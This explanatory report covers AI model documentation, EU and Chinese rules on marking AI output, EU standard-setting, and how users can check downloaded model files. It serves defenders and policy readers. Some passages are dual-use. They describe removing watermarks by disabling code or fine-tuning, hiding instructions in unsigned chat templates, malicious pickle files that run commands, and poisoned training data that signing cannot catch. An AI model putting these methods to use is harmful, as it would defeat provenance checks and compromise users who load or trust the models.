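| Maintenance and monitoring | One maintainer, reachable by e-mail. Corrections appear as new versions. No monitoring of downloaded copies. |
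| Governance | No certified management system. The maintainer checked this card on the day of release. |

The comparison listed under evaluation is probably the most valuable line for the shop, because it shows that fine-tuning weakened the model's refusals. The fine-tuner could leave it out under the base template. Even the default profile only recommends evaluation results, without specifying a comparison with the original model.

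Suppose the reposter copies this card unchanged for the quantised version. The hash no longer matches the file, the weights are no longer stored at 16 bits, and nobody has measured the new version's refusal rate. The copied card breaks NIST's one firm requirement because it identifies a different model. The shop could discover the mismatch by checking the hash, but not if the card gave only the name "RetailChat".

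### What EU law requires, and for whom

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to disclose different information to different audiences. The code of practice for these models has a Transparency chapter with a *Model Documentation Form*, which developers that sign the chapter fill in for each model and keep up to date. The form specifies who may see each item. The Act separately requires a summary of the training content, for which the European Commission published a template in July 2025.

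| Document | Typical contents | Who receives it | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation Form, items for downstream providers | Intended uses, licence, input and output types, hardware and software needed | Companies that build AI systems on the model | The developer makes it available and publishes a contact for requests |
| Documentation Form, items for authorities | Computing power and energy used in training, more detail on data and design | The EU's AI Office and national authorities | On request |
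| Training-data summary | Main types and sources of data, and how the developer processed them | Everyone | The developer publishes it |

These rules therefore give the public some information about the data but no right to the rest. In the template, developers list the top 10% of domain names, by volume, from which they collected web content, with a lower figure for smaller companies. A newspaper could learn that its site was a major source, but not which articles the developer used.

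If the shop builds its tool for the EU market, it could ask the laboratory for the items meant for downstream providers. Those items would cover the original model but not the fine-tuner's changes. The Act exempts many open-source models from the documentation duties but still requires the public summary.

NIST's template is for a single public document, and almost all of it is optional, whereas the EU's disclosure duties are binding but only officials receive the fullest answers. For an openly shared model, public documentation matters more, because neither the reposter nor most downloaders have any relationship with the developer.

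### How much companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, giving a company one point for each indicator on which it disclosed enough. Of the indicators, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use and effects.

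The team contacted 23 companies, and seven submitted reports on themselves. The team compiled reports for six others from public sources. Two researchers scored every indicator independently, agreed 89.4% of the time and resolved the rest by discussion. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by about 10 points on average.

The companies' final average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, those two shared nothing about their training data, their models' risks or their efforts to reduce those risks. On average, companies earned 27% of the available points for disclosing what goes into a model, 46% for the model itself and 49% for its use. No company adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and the tests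 used to evaluate its model, the omission CDT had raised with NIST.

The average had been 58 in 2024, but the fall reflects changes in method as well as in companies' behaviour. Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the indicators, made others stricter and changed the group of companies. Some companies also became more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy it used for its 2024 flagship model but did not do so in 2025.

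Five of the 13 companies had released the weights of their flagship models. These five averaged about 50 points, compared with about 35 for the other eight, mainly because IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are among the most influential, averaged 30. Without IBM, the average for open developers falls to about 39, slightly below the average for all 13 companies.

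How much a company discloses may depend more on who buys its models than on whether the weights are open. IBM, AI21 Labs, Writer and Amazon sell mainly to businesses. Stanford CRFM's project page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, reports that these four earned around five times as many points on data and other inputs as the remaining companies. Business customers can demand documents before they sign a contract, whereas someone who downloads a free model has no bargaining power. But thirteen companies are too few to settle the question, and the scores also reflect how much effort each company put into its report.

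The latest edition, from 2025, covers each company's flagship model as of May 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4. It excludes universities, non-profit developers, fine-tuners and reposters. According to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), the non-profit Partnership on AI has since reviewed more than 150 documents for a narrower study of how 13 providers report on their models after release, including on usage and incidents.

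The index also provides some evidence for a common template. For the six companies that did not submit reports, Wan and colleagues ran an AI agent alongside their own search. On average, the agent found relevant information the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and the researchers found information the agent had missed on eight. Specialists who spent weeks on the task still overlooked public disclosures, so an ordinary buyer would probably miss more.

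### Signed metadata and watermarks

A model card helps people who choose a model, but most people meet only its output. Two main techniques identify that output as AI-generated.

The first attaches a signed record to the file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group founded by companies including Adobe and Microsoft, publishes the best-known specification. When a service creates a picture, its software writes statements about the picture's origin, such as that a generative model made it, and signs them together with a hash of the picture. A viewer's software can then detect changes to the picture or the record by checking the signature and recomputing the hash. But anyone can delete the whole record, and a screenshot does not copy it.

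The second technique, *watermarking*, hides a pattern in the content itself, through tiny changes to a picture's pixels or through the choice of words in a text. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes one method for text. Before the model picks each token (a word or part of one), the software uses the previous token and a secret key to divide the vocabulary at random into a "green" and a "red" list. It then makes green tokens somewhat more likely. Readers don't notice the pattern, but someone with the key can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens.

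If the green list always holds half the vocabulary, ordinary text of *T* tokens should contain about *T*/2 green ones. The detector measures how far the actual count *G* exceeds that number:

*z* = (*G* − *T*/2) / √(*T*/4)

A text of 200 tokens with 140 green ones has a *z* of 40/√50, or about 5.7. Unmarked text would reach that score by chance less than once in ten million times. A 20-token reply with the same share of green tokens has a *z* of only 1.8, which unmarked text reaches far more often. Rewriting also weakens the signal. If someone replaced half of the 200 tokens with ordinary ones, the expected green count would fall to about 120 and *z* to 2.8, below the threshold of 4 that Kirchenbauer and colleagues used. In practice, rewriting weakens the signal more than this, because each new token also changes the green list for the next token.

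### The EU and Chinese marking rules

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a way that machines can detect. Deployers, who use these systems, must label deepfakes and some published text on matters of public interest. The European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, lists 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties and 2 December 2026 as the deadline for systems already on the market.

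Independent experts wrote a voluntary code on how to meet these duties, and the European Commission published it on 10 June 2026. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have since confirmed that the code is adequate for showing compliance. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to the Commission. A company that does not sign must show by other means that it complies.

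Providers who sign the code commit to marking their output, giving people a way to detect the marks, meeting quality requirements for both, and documenting their compliance. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, notes that no single technique meets the Act's demands for marks that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable. The code therefore encourages providers to combine several, such as metadata and watermarks. There is no agreed way to test a mark yet, so providers will initially rely on their own tests. NIST has considered a zero draft on measuring how well marking techniques work, but lists it only as a topic it may revisit.

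The code provides deployers with an EU icon in three variants. Text that a person has reviewed needs no label if someone takes editorial responsibility for it. According to Garina, the Commission's draft guidelines also left out clearly fictional scenes, such as talking animals, because nobody would take them for real. Breaches of Article 50 can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

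China's mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025, is more prescriptive. It took effect on 1 September 2025 together with government rules on labelling, and it requires AI-generated content to carry both a label that people can see or hear and a hidden one in the file's metadata. On a picture, the height of the visible label's text must be at least 5% of the length of the shortest side. An audio label can be speech or a rhythm that spells "AI" in Morse code. The hidden label records that the content is AI-generated, who produced it and an identifying number.

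Under the Chinese rules, online platforms also check uploaded files for the hidden label and tell viewers that the content is AI-generated if they find one. If the label is missing but the user declares the content to be AI-generated, the platform describes it as possibly AI-generated. If both are missing but the platform detects traces of generation, it describes the content as suspected to be AI-generated. Under the EU's draft guidelines, by contrast, a platform that only hosts other people's content is generally not a deployer, although very large platforms have separate duties under the Digital Services Act.

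### Marks on the output of open models

All these rules work best when a company generates the content on its own servers, because the company then controls the software that adds the mark. When a person runs an open-weight model, that person controls the software instead.

| Where the mark is added | Example | How a person with the weights can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| To the finished file | C2PA record, Chinese metadata label | Use software that does not add it, or delete it |
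| While the model picks its words | The green-list watermark | Run the model with ordinary software |
| In the weights | An image model trained to mark every picture | Alter the weights, for example by fine-tuning |

Removing a watermark often takes no skill. The software released with Stable Diffusion, an open image model, added a watermark after the model had made each picture. Fernandez and colleagues observed in *The Stable Signature* (2023) that users could switch off this watermark by disabling a single line of code. They proposed fine-tuning the part of the model that produces the final pixels, so that every picture would carry the mark whatever software people used.

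Watermarks built into a model's weights are harder to remove but not permanent. Hu and colleagues showed in *Stable Signature is Unstable* (2024) that further fine-tuning could erase the Stable Signature image watermark with little loss of picture quality. In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023), Gu and colleagues trained language models to produce watermarked text without special software, but the watermark faded when they fine-tuned the models on ordinary text. The fine-tuner in the running example could therefore weaken such a watermark by training on retail conversations, without knowing it existed.

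Drafts of the EU code tried to address this problem. According to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*, the first draft suggested that developers of open-weight models encode marks in the weights during training, to help those who build on the models comply. It also recommended terms of service that forbid removing watermarks. Mondaq's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI Generated Content* describes a fallback for content such as text, where metadata and watermarks are unreliable. A provider could keep logs or digital fingerprints of its output and check later whether a passage came from its system. The shop could do this for its customer service tool, but the laboratory has no record of what people generate on their own machines.

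Marks in the weights are still useful because most people who download a model have no reason to remove them. They would help the shop meet its duties and help detect some careless misuse. They would do little to stop a fraudster, who could remove the mark or choose an unmarked model. China's "suspected" category is meant to cover such unmarked content, but it depends on platforms recognising AI output from its traces alone. According to Garina, these forensic methods are not yet considered reliable enough.

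## Which standards carry legal force, and why do they take so long?

The EU AI Act gives special legal weight to standards that the European Commission has requested, checked and cited in the EU's Official Journal. By October 2026 only one AI standard had been cited: EN 18286:2026, on quality management for providers of AI systems. The citation came almost three years and five months after the Commission's request. The standard is meant for high-risk systems, which include hiring tools but not most chatbots. Developers of general-purpose models, including openly shared ones, have a voluntary code of practice instead.

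### What a citation gives a company

A company that follows a cited standard gets a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities treat it as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the European Commission's FAQ page, the burden then moves to the authorities to prove that the company does not comply.

Suppose a software firm uses the laboratory's chat model to build a tool that ranks job applicants. The AI Act classes such tools as high-risk, so Article 17 requires the firm to run a quality management system. If the firm follows EN 18286, an inspector who doubts that system has to show what is wrong with it. Harmonised standards are voluntary, so the firm may design its own system instead, but then it has to persuade the inspector that the system is adequate.

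In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) consider the presumption of conformity decisive for AI because the Act describes outcomes and processes but not how to achieve them. Without standards, each company would have to devise its own way to prove compliance, and assessors would struggle to compare companies' evidence.

The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard covers, so the firm in this example would still have to show by other means that its hiring tool is accurate and secure and that a person can oversee it.

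### From request to citation

| Step | What happens | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The Commission lists the legal requirements that standards should cover and sets deadlines | 22 May 2023, revised in June 2025 |
| Drafting | Experts appointed by national standards bodies write the text in JTC 21 | Working Group 2, on operational aspects |
| Public enquiry | National bodies vote on the draft, and anyone affected can comment | Opened 30 October 2025 |
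| Formal vote | National bodies accept or reject the final text | Closed 11 June 2026 |
| Adoption and publication | CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard, and their members sell it | Adopted 12 July 2026 |
| Commission review | Officials compare the standard with the Act and the request | Complete by October 2026 |
| Citation | The Official Journal publishes the reference, and the presumption begins | 14 October 2026 |

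The request's date comes from *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter from the European Ombudsman, the watchdog for EU institutions. The draft reached public enquiry seven weeks after its due date, according to iTeh's catalogue entry *prEN 18286*, and iTeh's entry for the finished standard records when the vote closed. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology policy, gives the last two dates and lists the citation as Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

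The European Commission follows the work on the standards closely but does not write them. In February 2026, it told the Ombudsman that it had seven officials in JTC 21 as observers without a vote. They explain the law to the drafters and try to catch problems early. About a dozen officials also reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and criticised the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

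For the final review, the Commission uses a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under it, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. Its requirements should concern a product's design and properties rather than the competence or resources of the company that makes it.

These criteria are hard to meet for AI. ISO/IEC 42001 and ETSI's security standard both let developers choose their own limits, and a chat model may answer the same question differently each time. The criterion about products also doesn't fit EN 18286 well, because a quality management standard mainly covers how an organisation works. But Article 17 requires a quality management system, so the drafters had little choice.

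Each cited standard has an annex that matches its clauses to the Act's requirements. Bisconti and Galisai want the match to be traceable clause by clause, because a vague annex weakens the presumption of conformity and makes lawsuits more likely. If the European Parliament or a member state formally objects to a cited standard, the Commission can keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

### Standards without the presumption

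Not every European standard has this legal effect. ISO/IEC 42001 has a European edition, but the Commission ruled it unsuitable for Article 17 because its concept of risk and overall objective differ from the Act's. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, which can include uncertainty about the organisation's own goals, while the Act addresses harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A laboratory with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may find EN 18286 easier to adopt, but the certificate gives it no presumption of conformity. ETSI EN 304 223 also provides no such presumption under the Act.

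The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, and EN 18286 covers one of them. Drafts, marked "pr", cover other areas, including risk management (prEN 18228) and cybersecurity (prEN 18282). The prEN 18229 series has one part on logging, transparency and human oversight and another on accuracy and robustness. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated on 21 October 2026, describes every standard except EN 18286 as still under development.

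CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* exaggerates when it says that "this standard changes everything", because the standards for the other nine areas are still missing. A quality management system requires the hiring firm to test its tool and keep records, but the firm will have to wait for those other standards to learn which tests and records would satisfy the more technical articles.

### General-purpose models rest on a code

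The Act would also give a presumption of conformity to general-purpose models that follow a cited standard. But the Commission had not requested such a standard by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research, so none is on the way. If it requested one now and the work took as long as it did for EN 18286, the first citation would come in 2030.

Until then, developers can rely on the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Commission has endorsed the code and describes it as a practical tool similar to harmonised standards. Signatories can point to it when the Commission's AI Office asks how they comply, while other developers must explain their own methods. But signing brings no presumption of conformity, so the AI Office could find that a signatory had broken the law without first having to rebut one.

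The signatories the Commission listed in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese company was on the list. Several of the most influential publishers of open weights were therefore outside the code from the start, though the Act still applies to them if they offer their models in the EU.

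A harmonised standard would eventually take over the code's role, because Article 53 of the Act lets developers use a code to demonstrate compliance only until such a standard exists. A standard could give the laboratory in the running example real legal protection. But the laboratory might find a standard harder to influence, since it would have to work through a national standards body.

### When the rules apply

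The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, partly because the standards were late. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is dated 8 July. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). One of the law's recitals says that late standards and slow preparation by national governments had made the compliance burden "heavier than expected".

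| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models, at first without fines |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, and enforcement of those that apply |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans added by the amendment, and marking duties for generative systems already on the market |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring |
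| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products covered by Annex I |

Before the amendment, the two sets of high-risk rules were due in August 2026 and August 2027, so companies gained 16 and 12 months. The Commission first proposed tying the new dates to the availability of standards, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported, but the final law fixes them. Fixed dates are probably better, because under the Commission's proposal a committee that failed to agree could have postponed the law, and some of its members work for companies that the law will regulate. The drawback is that the high-risk rules will apply in December 2027 even if the drafts on risk management and cybersecurity are unfinished.

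The duties for general-purpose models took effect without a standard having to be finished first. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August.

### Other ways to make a document binding

The United States has no federal equivalent of the presumption of conformity for AI. NIST's frameworks are voluntary, but state laws, purchasing rules and contracts can give them force.

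A Texas AI law, in effect since 1 January 2026, gives companies a defence if they find a violation through their own internal review and otherwise substantially comply with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. The law refers to the most recent version of the profile, so NIST could change the conditions for this defence by revising the profile. In the EU, by contrast, the Commission must cite a new edition of a standard before that edition carries a presumption of conformity.

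SB 53, a California law that took effect on the same day, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they incorporate national and international standards. Developers can choose which standards to use, but the framework has to describe their choice.

Governments can also set conditions as customers. In December 2025 the White House's budget office told federal agencies to ask for model, system or data cards when they buy language models. This gives developers that want federal business a commercial reason to write one, although no law requires them to.

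A private contract can also give a standard legal force. If the online shop pays a company to host its customer service tool, the contract could require the host to conform to ETSI EN 304 223. The shop could then enforce in court every "shall" in the standard that applies to the host. It cannot do this with the reposter, because it downloaded the reposter's files for free and never negotiated a contract.

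China uses the most direct method. Its government can make a standard compulsory, as it did with the labelling standard GB 45438-2025.

### Why the European standards are late

CEN and CENELEC missed two deadlines for the standards, April 2025 in the first request and August 2025 in the revised one. They then aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

Standards in this field normally take years to develop. ISO/IEC 27090 took four years, although it contains only guidance. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, entered into force in December 2024. The first standard to support it is dated 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. EN 18286 also appeared about two years after the AI Act became law, although its drafters had received their request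 more than a year before the law was final.

Part of the delay comes from the size of the committee, because a large group is slow to reach agreement without sustained opposition. More than 160 people attended JTC 21's meeting in Stavanger in May 2025, according to ETUC, and Commission officials there pressed for timely delivery.

The larger obstacle is scientific. Bisconti and Galisai point out that a standard needs stable methods that independent parties can apply with consistent results, and that AI lacks such methods for several reasons. Engineers can suppress the variation in a model's outputs in a laboratory, but laboratory conditions often differ from real use. Companies often rely on poorly documented data collected by others. Models also change after launch, so one evaluation is not enough, but repeating it in full after every update could cost too much.

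To handle varying outputs, they propose that standards define reproducibility as the stability of a measured property. For example, two test centres might each give the hiring tool the same 1,000 applications several times. The centres would need to find error rates within a specified margin of each other, even if the tool's text differed, and report how much the rates varied between runs. To handle updates, the standard would define which changes a company can monitor automatically and which require a formal reassessment.

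Acceptable error rates are harder to settle, because AI products vary too much for one figure to suit them all. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that general standards specify methods and evidence, and that separate profiles for sectors such as health care or banking add the thresholds.

This is a sensible division of work, but it means that the ten areas in the Commission's request are only the lower layer. The hiring firm could follow all of those standards and still not know what error rate is acceptable until somebody wrote a profile for recruitment. The paper does not estimate how long this second round of standards would take.

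NIST sorted topics by readiness and put conformity assessment among those not yet ready, which supports this explanation of the delay. The Commission requested standards on conformity assessment and accuracy anyway, because the Act needs them. The first standard to emerge concerns quality management, probably because drafters could draw on decades of practice in other industries.

### The October 2025 shortcut

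In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed to two exceptional measures. They asked JTC 21 to form a small drafting group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed a standard to skip the formal vote if its public enquiry has a positive result.

National bodies can still reject a draft at the enquiry, but they no longer vote on the corrected text. CEN and CENELEC said that JTC 21 would address any comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard, with work on that version starting immediately after publication. A company could therefore build its procedures around an edition with weaknesses the committee already knew about, and then have to revise those procedures a year or two later.

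EN 18286 seems to have gone through the full procedure, since iTeh's entry for the finished standard records a formal vote. It was still faster than forecast, as iTeh's entry for the draft listed a publication date of 31 January 2027. The enquiry, vote and adoption took less than nine months, whereas about two years and five months passed between the request and the start of the enquiry, so the full procedure is not always the main cause of delay.

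### Who writes the standards, and who can read them

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It argued that a few large companies dominated AI standard-setting, and that the public had a right to know who was drafting rules with legal effect. It asked for the experts' affiliations, the names of consultants' clients, and the committees' minutes and working documents.

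The European Commission answered that the work needs technical expertise from industry and that private companies are the main users of the standards. It also cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of JTC 21's experts.

That figure does not settle the dispute, because "independents" could include consultants with industry clients, which is why the complainants wanted those clients disclosed. A headcount also does not measure who writes the drafts or who can afford to attend every meeting. Outsiders cannot check the figure, because the committee's code of conduct bars participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation without consent. Even the Commission can see only which national body appointed each expert.

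Civil society has some influence. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, leads the working group that wrote EN 18286. The trade union confederation ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the start. EU grants pay for much of this participation. ANEC receives an average of €1.37 million a year and ETUC €366,000, but this money has to cover standards of every kind, from toys to machinery. The environmental group ECOS mostly monitors the AI work.

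National standards bodies sell the finished standards, so a fine-tuner working alone would normally have to pay to read one. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the *Public.Resource.Org* case that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that an overriding public interest justifies disclosing them. The Commission accepts that it must disclose such standards once the Official Journal has cited them, as it has now done for EN 18286. It does not accept this duty for drafts, agendas or minutes, and says that releasing preparatory texts would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

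In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted that the court had not decided whether the public interest also extends to minutes and lists of participants. She closed the case on 25 November with a finding of no maladministration (European Ombudsman, 2026). But she also asked the Commission to seek more openness in the process (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

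### Is slow consensus worth the wait?

The slow procedure is justified in part because it gives people affected by a standard a chance to change it. Any stakeholder can comment during the public enquiry, and a vote by national bodies gives small countries a say. A standard written by a few companies in six months would reach the market sooner, but courts and regulators would have less reason to trust it. This matters more for harmonised standards than for ordinary ones, because authorities would find it harder to act against a company that followed a weak harmonised standard.

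However, a long procedure can limit who takes part. The European Commission lists the length of projects and the cost of taking part among the main difficulties for consumer, environmental and labour groups. A large company can pay an engineer to attend meetings for three years, while a charity may have to choose between AI and its other work. Long projects therefore tend to favour the participants that critics already consider too powerful. The small drafting group of 2025 carries a similar risk, because its members were those who had been able to stay active.

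Delay also raises costs for the companies the standards are supposed to help. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI, including Mistral and Helsing, and described harmonised standards as the cornerstone of efficient compliance. Without a standard to use, a start-up has to pay lawyers and engineers to interpret the Act, an expense that a large competitor can absorb more easily.

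The complaint about secrecy is the strongest, because addressing it would take almost no time. CEN and CENELEC could publish the experts' affiliations and the minutes of meetings without adding a step to the procedure. Their commercial interest may justify withholding draft text they hope to sell, but it hardly applies to affiliations. The complaint about missing science can't be resolved by changing the voting rules, which won't produce a reliable test of accuracy. The committee would do better to publish standards for methods that already work and review them often.

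If the standards fail, the Commission can write *common specifications* itself, which also give a presumption of conformity. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so, though it was considering guidance to fill the gaps. In October it proposed changes to the whole European standardisation system, which would make it faster and give smaller companies more representation, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). The changes will probably come too late for most of the current AI drafts, but they could shape a future standard for general-purpose models.

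## Can a user verify that a downloaded model is what its maker released?

The online shop in the running example has no contract with the reposter, so it has to check the file itself. It can scan the file for harmful code and, if the publisher signed it, confirm who published it and that nobody has changed it since. But signing was very rare on Hugging Face when researchers last counted, and the laboratory's signature on its own weights does not cover a copy that someone else has quantised.

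### Model files that can run code

Some model files contain instructions as well as numbers. *Pickle*, Python's built-in way of saving objects, stores a list of steps for rebuilding an object. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that when someone loads the file, a small interpreter inside Python carries out these steps in order. A step can create a number or a list, but it can also import and call almost any Python function. Developers use this freedom to rebuild complicated models, but an attacker can use it to run operating system commands on the victim's computer as soon as the model loads. According to *Beyond F1* (2026), Python's documentation warns of this danger.

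A format that stores only data avoids the problem. Hugging Face released one, called safetensors, in September 2022. A safetensors file holds the values of the weights and contains no instructions for the loading program to run. GGUF, a common format for quantised language models that people run on their own computers, is also a data format, according to *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026). But a safe weights file does not make a repository safe, because some repositories also include Python scripts that run when the model loads.

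The PyTorch library partly protects users who load pickle files. Since version 2.6, its loader has by default allowed only a short list of functions. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and found that 219 (15.4%) contained a model this loader would reject. Some other libraries turn the restriction off so that their models will load, which removes the protection for their users.

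Pickle seems to be much less common among new models than among old ones. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues looked at 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and, judging by file extensions, found pickle files in about 44.9%. Qin and colleagues studied 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 that had more than 1,000 monthly downloads. They used Hugging Face's scan results, checked the unscanned files themselves, and found that 929 (9.3%) of the repositories used pickle. Much of the difference probably comes from age, because the earlier study included old repositories. People still download many of those, and publishers who switch to safetensors often leave the pickle version in place.

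### What hub scanners catch and miss

Hugging Face scans every file each time someone changes a repository and shows the result next to the file. If a file has no result, its scan may be pending or may have failed, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. Hugging Face also uses PickleScan, which inspects pickle files, and shows results from the security companies JFrog and Protect AI.

PickleScan reads a file without loading it and compares the functions the file would call with lists of safe and dangerous ones. It can miss an attack that uses a harmful function not on the dangerous list, and it can flag a harmless model that needs a function on that list.

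False alarms are common. Qin and colleagues found Hugging Face scan results for 8,859 pickle files. The hub had labelled 5,840 of them "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". They inspected all 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found nothing malicious. Most were image-recognition models that used an ordinary Python function that attacks can also use. Users who see many false warnings may start to ignore them.

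Another approach is to run each model in a controlled environment and watch what it does to the operating system. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, built ModelShield to do this. They ran it on 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs between 25 March and 5 May 2026. It found 41 malicious models, all among the 105,000 from Hugging Face, or about one in 2,600 of the models from that hub.

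Ali and Case then ran four existing scanners on the 41 malicious models. The table also includes results from a separate set of 252 harmless models.

| Tool | Malicious uploads caught, out of 41 | Harmless models wrongly flagged, out of 252 |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 12 | 16 |
| PickleScan | 23 | 16 |
| Fickling | 33 | 252 |
| ModelAudit | 38 | 91 |
| ModelShield | 41 | 0 |

The comparison favours ModelShield because the 41 models are the ones it found. In a smaller check on 10,000 models, the four scanners together flagged 565. Only eight of these were malicious, and ModelShield had caught five of them, so the full sample probably contained more than 41 malicious models. ModelShield can also miss harmful code that does not run during the test.

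One of the 41 gave an attacker remote control of any computer that loaded it. It stayed on Hugging Face for three days and was downloaded 108 times without any of the hub's scanners flagging it. A careful user could have noticed before loading it that the weights file was only about 10 kilobytes, while the language model it supposedly contained should have taken up about 300 megabytes.

Security companies report much larger totals. According to The Next Web (2026), Protect AI had examined more than four million models and found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them. That is 1.3% of models, over 30 times the rate that Ali and Case found. Suspicious code is not necessarily an attack, so false alarms probably explain much of the gap. Tools that run the models seem to raise fewer false alarms. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) describes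 one such tool, which was tested on files from 40,162 Hugging Face repositories. Every file it flagged proved to be malicious.

Even a perfect scanner for harmful code would not show whose model a file contains. If someone replaced the laboratory's weights with those of a worse model in safetensors format, the scan would find nothing wrong.

### How model signing works

Security practitioners at a 2024 industry meeting asked how anyone could know that a copy of Meta's Llama on Hugging Face was really Llama, which *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025) lists among the meeting's open questions. The hashes that ETSI's security standard requires are only part of an answer, because an attacker who can replace a model on a web page can often replace the hash beside it. A signature helps by tying the hashes to an identity.

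The OpenSSF Model Signing specification, or OMS, defines a common format for such signatures. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe it as a standard, but by the definitions used here it is a framework. If the laboratory used OMS with Sigstore, a free signing service, the process would run as follows:

1. The signing program computes a hash of each file in the model's folder, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.
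2. It lists the files and their hashes in a *manifest*.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key and saves the signature in a separate file, so the model itself does not change.
4. Sigstore records the signature and the signer's identity in a public log.
5. After downloading the model, the fine-tuner's program recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest, and checks the signature and the signer's identity.

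If anyone has changed a listed file, its hash will no longer match the one in the manifest. If they have also edited the manifest to hide the change, the signature check will fail.

The laboratory can choose what kind of key to use in the third step. OMS accepts long-lived keys and certificates, which a company may already have. Sigstore offers a *keyless* alternative, which still uses a key but doesn't require the publisher to store it. The publisher logs in through an existing account, such as one on the code-sharing site GitHub, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate naming that account. This leaves no old signing key for an attacker to steal. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that Sigstore's log shows who signed a file but not which hub distributed it.

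The downloader has to know whose signature to expect. In Maruseac and colleagues' example of the Sigstore verification command, the user enters the expected identity and the service that confirms it. An impostor could open an account with a name similar to the laboratory's, upload an altered model and sign it with a valid signature under the impostor's own identity. The laboratory should therefore publish its signing identity outside the hub, such as on its own website.

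A signature also covers only the files in the manifest. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), publishers commonly sign only some files, such as the weights, and leave out templates and configuration files. A chat template arranges a conversation in the form the model expects, and an attacker can hide instructions in it without changing the weights. The OMS format can cover the whole folder, so this gap comes from how publishers use it.

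Most importantly, a valid signature is not evidence that a model behaves safely. Google (2025) notes that signing protects users only if the system that trained the model was trustworthy. If an attacker poisoned the laboratory's training data, the laboratory would sign the poisoned model and every check would pass. The fine-tuner could also validly sign RetailChat, the model in the sample card, even though it refuses fewer dangerous requests than the laboratory's original.

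### Who signs and who checks

*An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed commits in only 132 of 63,182 model repositories on Hugging Face (0.21%). A commit is a recorded change to a repository, and commit signing predates OMS. There appear to be no recent figures for OMS signatures on Hugging Face.

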